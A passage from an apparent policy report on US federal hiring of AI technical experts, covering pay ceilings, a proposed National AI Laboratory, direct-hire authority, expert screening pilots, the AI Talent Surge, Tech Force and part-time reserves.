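The obvious risk is favouritism. Mahmood acknowledges that the government designed its hiring rules to prevent it, but thinks they now mostly cause delay. The dispute at VA suggests that Congress will still want to know why particular people got higher pay. An agency could reduce the risk by having technical experts from elsewhere in government assess the candidates, though that would take longer.

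NIST already has its own authority of this kind. The Commerce secretary can appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals there outside the usual rules on hiring and pay, according to the statute in FindLaw's *Hiring critical technical experts*. The law allows 15 appointments, with salaries up to the vice president's, which was $272,100 in 2023, about 15% above EX-I. The same margin today would put the limit at around $292,000, or $95,000 more than the EX-IV ceiling.

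This authority is well suited to CAISI's senior researchers and team leads, but the 15 posts are for the whole of NIST. CAISI did not offer the higher pay in its December 2025 advertisement for a research scientist, which capped the salary at the EX-IV rate.

The authority expires in August 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would extend it to the end of 2035 and double the number of posts to 30, but would not change the pay limit.

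### Experts on someone else's payroll

The Federation of American Scientists wants to avoid federal pay scales altogether by creating a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that the Commerce Department would sponsor. The laboratory would study and evaluate AI models, develop standards and advise on export controls.

The Federation says a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It gives no estimate for the full laboratory but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

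The laboratory would probably cost more than that comparison suggests. The Software Engineering Institute's budget is about $186,000 per person, including overheads. The Institute for Progress estimates that a CAISI technical employee on capped pay costs $350,000, and at that rate $130 million would pay for about 370 people. A laboratory that paid salaries much closer to industry's could afford even fewer. An FFRDC avoids the legal limits on pay, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

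A new FFRDC would also take time to set up. Recent ones have needed about 18 months from the first announcement, which the Federation admits is long for AI. NIST's existing cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months, from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. The Commerce Department would have to show that no existing organisation could do the work, choose an operator and secure steady funding.

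The Federation hopes that research freedom would attract staff, but that freedom would depend partly on the sponsor. After concerns about how it managed its laboratories, the Energy Department tightened its oversight of them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. If the Commerce Department restricts what CAISI publishes, it might also try to restrict a laboratory it funds.

A quicker option is to borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with their home institution. A professor could spend two years at CAISI and then return to the same job. If the National AI Laboratory existed, it could also lend researchers to CAISI.

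The Act does not cover company staff, so Mahmood wants to extend the Pentagon's Public-Private Talent Exchange, which brings them in for limited terms, to AI jobs across the government. This would give agencies access to the right people but make conflicts of interest harder to manage, because an engineer who expects to return to an AI company has a reason to treat its models leniently.

The Senate bill would require fellows, contractors and consultants who do AI work for an agency to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", which only federal officials may carry out. Inspectors general would check every year what these people were doing and who was paying them. An outside expert could still test a model and explain the results, but the agency would need an official who understood the results well enough to decide what to do.

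## Hiring faster under the same ceilings: direct hire, the AI Talent Surge and Tech Force

Agencies can also try to hire AI experts faster and screen them better under the existing pay ceilings. If slow hiring and poor screening are the main obstacles, this should bring in many more people. The Biden and Trump administrations each ran a large recruitment drive of this kind.

### What direct hire removes

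Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. The Foundation for American Innovation says that critical technical jobs often take six to nine months. The ordinary competitive process works like this:

1. The agency advertises the job on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site.
2. Applicants send a résumé and usually rate their own skills in a questionnaire.
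3. Human resources (HR) staff decide who is qualified.
4. They rate and rank the qualified applicants and apply veterans' preference, which moves eligible veterans up the list.
5. The hiring manager gets a list of candidates, called a certificate, and either picks someone or starts again.
6. The agency makes an offer, runs background checks and brings the new employee on board.

Direct-hire authority removes step 4. If OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, an agency can choose any qualified applicant, as OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains. The agency must still advertise the job, check minimum qualifications and follow the rules that protect displaced federal employees. Direct hire doesn't change the new employee's grade or pay ceiling, and it doesn't speed up security clearances.

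On December 29, 2023, OPM authorized direct hire nationwide for AI jobs from GS-9 to GS-15. The authority covers IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts who help design and develop AI systems. It lasts until December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner. Data scientists and operations researchers fall under a separate authority for science and technology jobs, which starts at GS-11. Neither authority would help Maya, the fictional data science graduate, because the Pentagon would hire her at GS-7.

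### The case that screening is the problem

Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Remco Zwetsloot, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's paper, think the government loses many willing candidates at step 3. They say that HR staff with no background in the subject evaluate the applicants for 90% of openings, and that the questionnaires favour applicants who claim to be expert in everything. They accept that federal pay is often uncompetitive but argue that better screening can improve hiring without raising salaries.

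They support this with two figures. The first is that only 51% of jobs posted on USAJOBS lead to a hire. This figure probably comes from OPM's *Federal Hiring and Selection Outcome Dashboard*, which tracks competitive hiring. Federal News Network's *Agencies struggle to find qualified talent through public job postings* gives similar numbers. Agencies selected someone from 53% of the announcements that relied on self-ratings, and made an offer after about 57% of those that added a test from OPM. The difference between these two rates is small, and an announcement can also fail because the agency loses its funding or the chosen candidate says no.

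Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot write that two pilots in 2019 raised the share of qualified applicants reaching managers from 0 to 52%. The U.S. Digital Service (a White House technology team) and OPM had people who knew the job read the résumés and interview applicants before anyone counted as qualified.

The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) shows that the 52% is actually the share of qualified applicants whom managers selected in one of the two pilots. In that pilot, at the Interior Department, managers chose 13 of 25 qualified applicants, after choosing none of the 73 supposedly qualified applicants in an earlier round. In the other pilot, at the Department of Health and Human Services, the share rose from 3 of 124 to 7 of 36, or from about 2% to 19%.

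These are still good results, but the comparison overstates how much the pilots helped. Interior's zero comes from a single hiring round, and the Digital Service looked for agencies whose earlier lists had failed, according to its *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019), so some improvement was likely anyway. The jobs were GS-13 IT posts, including system administrators, and each announcement drew so many applicants that it closed within two days. AI research posts may attract far fewer qualified people.

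The pilots were not especially fast either. Interior took two and a half months to get from an announcement to a list of candidates, and Health and Human Services took three and a half. Managers then made their first selections within 11 to 16 days, compared with a government average of 37.

A smaller test gives better evidence that HR screening is unreliable. The Digital Service asked two HR specialists to review all 388 résumés from the pilots, using criteria the experts had written. The specialists disagreed with the experts, and often with each other. Direct hire alone would not fix this, though agencies can combine it with expert screening.

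The method takes a lot of staff time for a small team. Each pilot needed at least five vacancies for the same job and six to eight experts, who could each spend up to 50 hours on it. CAISI would probably have to borrow assessors from other agencies.

### When candidates say no

Agencies can share the cost of hiring by pooling it, with one announcement, one assessment and one list of candidates. In 2020 the Digital Service organised a pooled round for data scientists, some of whom specialised in machine learning. It attracted 513 applicants in two days, and 23 data scientists from eleven agencies assessed them, according to the Digital Service's *Government-wide hiring*.

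The table compares this round with others that used expert screening. The figures are from the Digital Service's *Results*.

| Job | Grade | Selected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists, several agencies | GS-13/14 | 105 | 50 (48%) |
| Data scientists, Medicare and Medicaid agency | GS-12/13 | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| IT specialists, National Park Service (2019 pilot) | GS-13 | 13 | 13 (100%) |
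| Foreign affairs officers, State Department | GS-13 | 76 | 73 (96%) |
| Grants specialists, several agencies | GS-11 | 41 | 13 (32%) |

The pooled data scientist round is the closest of these to AI hiring, and fewer than half of its selections led to an accepted offer. Low pay may be part of the reason, but most of the data scientists selected by the Medicare and Medicaid agency accepted, even though its jobs were at slightly lower grades. Grants specialists had the lowest acceptance rate, though technology companies were presumably not competing for them.

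Pooling may itself have lowered the rates, because candidates can wait a long time for an agency to choose them from a shared list, and several agencies may select the same person. The CDO Council's *Data Scientist Hiring Pilot* reports that 29 of the 50 data scientists who accepted did so in the first two months, although the list stayed open for about a year. To separate the effect of pay from that of delay, agencies would need to ask candidates why they declined.

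### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI started the AI Talent Surge, a government-wide recruitment drive with a single application site. In the following month, AI applications to the government's technology recruitment programmes rose by an average of 288%, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

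By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people themselves, and the recruitment programmes had added 22. The White House put the total at over 200 by July.

The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" jobs together, a group that included lawyers, privacy specialists, program managers and recruiters as well as data scientists and software engineers. It did not say how many of the first hires had technical AI jobs. For two fellowship programs that planned to hire 114 technologists in 2024, it expected 35 AI-specific fellows and 51 AI-enabling ones. If the first 172 hires split in the same proportion, about 70 had AI-specific jobs, and far fewer would have been able to test the most advanced models.

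The number of hires was small partly because there were few openings. The Digital Service had 507 applicants with AI or related skills but expected to hire only eight more people by May 2024. Most of the other 499 could not have joined at any salary. Civilian agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed at least 350 beyond that. The task force's first recommendation was that Congress provide more money.

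The task force also told the president that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles, and that this made it harder for agencies to compete. It supported OPM's request to Congress for higher limits on special rates and critical position pay.

Agencies used direct hire for only about 30% of their AI and AI-enabling job announcements, including those for a 50-person AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security. Agencies may not have needed it for the others, or their HR offices may have been slow to adopt it.

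President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The direct-hire authority for AI jobs survived. Some of the Surge's recruits were still on probation when the 2025 cuts began, but others stayed. The U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026, as Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*. The fellowship lasts two years, so most of that class must have joined around the summer of 2024, during the Surge.

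These gains were small compared with the losses. Almost 20,000 technology employees left the government in the 2025 downsizing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That is about a hundred times as many as the Surge had brought in by July 2024.

### Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM announced Tech Force, which recruits mostly early-career technologists for two-year stints in agencies. OPM wanted 1,000 of them by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The Biden administration had recruited in similar ways, through multi-agency job postings and technology recruitment programmes, as Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*.

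About 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. OPM tests and screens applicants centrally, then gives agencies shared lists of those who pass. By June 2 the lists contained 911 people: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts, according to Kupor's *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026).

Agencies were much slower to put Tech Force recruits to work. In late May they had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started. FedScoop (2026) reported that the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, expected more than 100 to be at work the following month. About 60 were at work in June. By November 17 the number at work had reached "just about 500", half the original target (Alder, 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). Kupor said the programme was going really well, and OPM still expects to reach 1,000.

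Tech Force pays far more than most early-career federal jobs. OPM advertised salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000 at the program's launch, mostly at GS-13 or GS-14, and by May 2026 the range was $150,000 to $200,000. The Digital Corps starts its fellows in Washington at GS-9, on $86,000. If Maya got a Tech Force job, she would earn more than the $145,000 the technology firm offered her. OPM offers these salaries by placing recruits in a higher grade, without changing any ceiling.

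It may cause resentment, however. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the usual experience and skills of GS-14 employees, and that it was unclear how this would affect their colleagues' morale.

### Why so few had started

Most of the known delays came after candidates had passed OPM's screening. Kupor's June memo told agencies to deal with slow interview panels, unconfirmed funding, questions about job classification, and delays in security checks and onboarding. Agency HR offices were also unsure which rules applied. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* had warned of friction because OPM recruits the fellows but agencies hire, onboard and pay for them. It recommended interim security clearances and dedicated funding from Congress.

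Tech Force hires under its own authority rather than direct hire. That authority exempts it from the usual priority for laid-off federal employees, but veterans' preference still applies. Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that the preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post. The Digital Service had concluded from its 2019 pilots that complaints about veterans' preference were often really about weak assessments. When experts screened applicants first, 5 of the 25 people who qualified at the Interior Department were veterans.

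Kupor's memo does not list pay among the barriers, but it is about what agencies should do faster, so it would not necessarily mention candidates who turned down offers. Kupor also asks agencies to track declined offers. That number would be much more informative than the 35,000 expressions of interest, which take very little effort to make.

The 911 vetted candidates are good evidence that a salary of $150,000 or more attracts plenty of early-career technologists, and that the main obstacle to hiring them was the hiring process. But Tech Force doesn't show that a better process is enough on its own, because it also raised starting pay substantially. It provides even less evidence about senior AI researchers, because none of the three lists was for research scientists, and experts who ignore federal jobs because of the salary don't appear in the application figures.

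### Taking leave from a company

Tech Force has a second route for more experienced people, in which managers from partner companies take leave to work for the government. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, have agreed to supply these managers and to help train recruits. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were among the first partners OPM announced.

These managers can keep their deferred compensation, which is pay promised for a later date, often in stock. The Justice Department approved the arrangement in a March 2026 memo, although ethics experts are uneasy about it.

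For some people, keeping their stock could be worth more than a higher federal salary. Suppose half the pay of the engineer earning $500,000 a year is stock, and the company's plan lets the stock keep vesting during two years of leave. The engineer's loss on an EX-IV salary would fall from $605,600 to $105,600. Even a federal salary of $400,000 would leave a loss of $200,000 if the engineer gave up the stock.

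The conflict-of-interest law still applies, so the route is better suited to managing software projects than to testing the employer's AI models. It has also started slowly, with only three or four managers going through onboarding in May 2026.

### Talent teams and reserves

The proposed AI Talent Act would create specialist teams to recruit AI staff and have agencies share lists of candidates. OPM already runs shared lists, but agencies can be slow to use them, as they were with Tech Force. The teams could help more than the lists if they have the time and authority to follow up on interviews, funding and security checks. Kupor wants more recruitment drives for individual departments, modelled on NASA Force, which began in March 2026.

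Other proposals would use AI experts without asking them to leave their jobs. Mahmood's paper for the America First Policy Institute suggests a part-time reserve, and NSPM-11, a 2026 presidential national security memorandum, provides for a strategic reserve. The pay ceiling matters much less for part-time service. If the $500,000 engineer took unpaid leave to work 30 days a year at the EX-IV rate, they would lose about $35,000 a year, compared with $302,800 for full-time service.

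The law also makes it easier to pay reservists. An agency can count people as "special government employees" if it expects them to work no more than 130 days a year, and the ban on outside pay for government work does not apply to them. The conflict-of-interest law still applies, so reservists from universities would be easier to use for testing models than those from AI companies. The personnel pilots in the annual defence bill could help show which candidates are deterred by pay, if the Pentagon records who turns down an offer and why.
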